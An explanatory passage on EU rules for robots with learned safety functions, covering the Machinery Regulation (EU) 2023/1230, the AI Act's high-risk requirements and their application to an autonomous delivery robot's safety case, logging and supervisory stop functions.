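In December 2026, the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC, which has no category for learned safety functions, still governs new machinery in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. The first printed version gave the date as 14 January, but a correction changed it, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Robots placed on the market under the Directive before 20 January 2027 may still be sold afterwards.

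The Regulation covers most powered machines with moving parts, from industrial arms to disinfection robots. It excludes type-approved road vehicles, military and police machines, many household appliances, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. The laboratory exclusion does not obviously cover a prototype on a public pavement. A delivery robot limited to walking pace would normally count as machinery, but traffic law determines whether it may use the pavement. A company that builds robots for its own use counts as their manufacturer.

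Several requirements correspond closely to the delivery robot's safety case. Faults in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. Outside an enclosed zone, an autonomous mobile machine must detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. Where relevant, it also needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

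The safety case for the delivery robot must therefore cover its mobile connection to the depot. Another requirement is that a lost connection must not create a hazardous situation, so stopping on the spot will not be enough if the operator later adds a route with crossings.

The Regulation also requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for a year. A ROS 2 trace could supply some of this data if the manufacturer protects it against tampering.

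A change made after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that requires certain further protective measures. An operator who retrains a network could meet this definition, and take on the duties of a manufacturer, if the retraining makes a new protective device necessary. An update the manufacturer had planned would not meet it, even if the update invalidated every earlier trial.

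### Learned safety functions in EU law

Under the Machinery Regulation, an outside body must assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Union justifies this in the recitals by citing these functions' data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. The recitals also exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions.

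It is unclear whether this covers a network that the manufacturer trains before sale and then freezes, a question Cristal Standards (2025) also raises. A frozen network no longer learns, which suggests that it is exempt. But it still depends on data and is hard to interpret, which are two of the reasons given for outside assessment. A cautious manufacturer that uses such a network to detect people would plan for the assessment.

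This gives manufacturers a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learned components out of the safety functions. If a neural network only steers the robot, while a conventional scanner and an analysed fallback provide the protection, the manufacturer can argue that no learned component performs a safety function, though the strength of that argument depends on the quality of the fallback.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed when these requirements take effect and how they apply to machinery. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of them will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission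 must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data governance, logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

*Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, includes a UK government memorandum on which machines will count as high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, meaning that it is intended to reduce risks or that its failure could endanger people or property. AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify. The machine must also belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides for outside assessment, even if the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following standards. According to the memorandum, relatively few current machines are likely to meet both conditions.

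| Rules | Robots covered | Learned safety functions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | No separate route | Published, voluntary |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Hazards from wrong decisions, but no detailed method | Published, voluntary |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | The safety case must address them | Published, voluntary |
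| Machinery Directive | Most robots sold as machines | No category | Applies until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most robots sold as machines | Outside assessment if "self-evolving" | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act's high-risk requirements | Machines in listed categories with AI as a safety component | Data, oversight, logging and other duties | Due in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

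Some AI Act duties already apply to robots that are not high-risk. Companies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee any particular level. At the delivery company, these staff would include the operators who supervise the robot and decide when to stop it.

The Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity rules may still change. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the Commission to postpone them to December 2027. None of the amendments that IBF Solutions lists up to 27 July 2026 postpones them. A company that plans to sell a delivery robot in the EU in early 2027 should therefore prepare to show that its safety-critical software is protected against tampering and that the robot records any change to that software.
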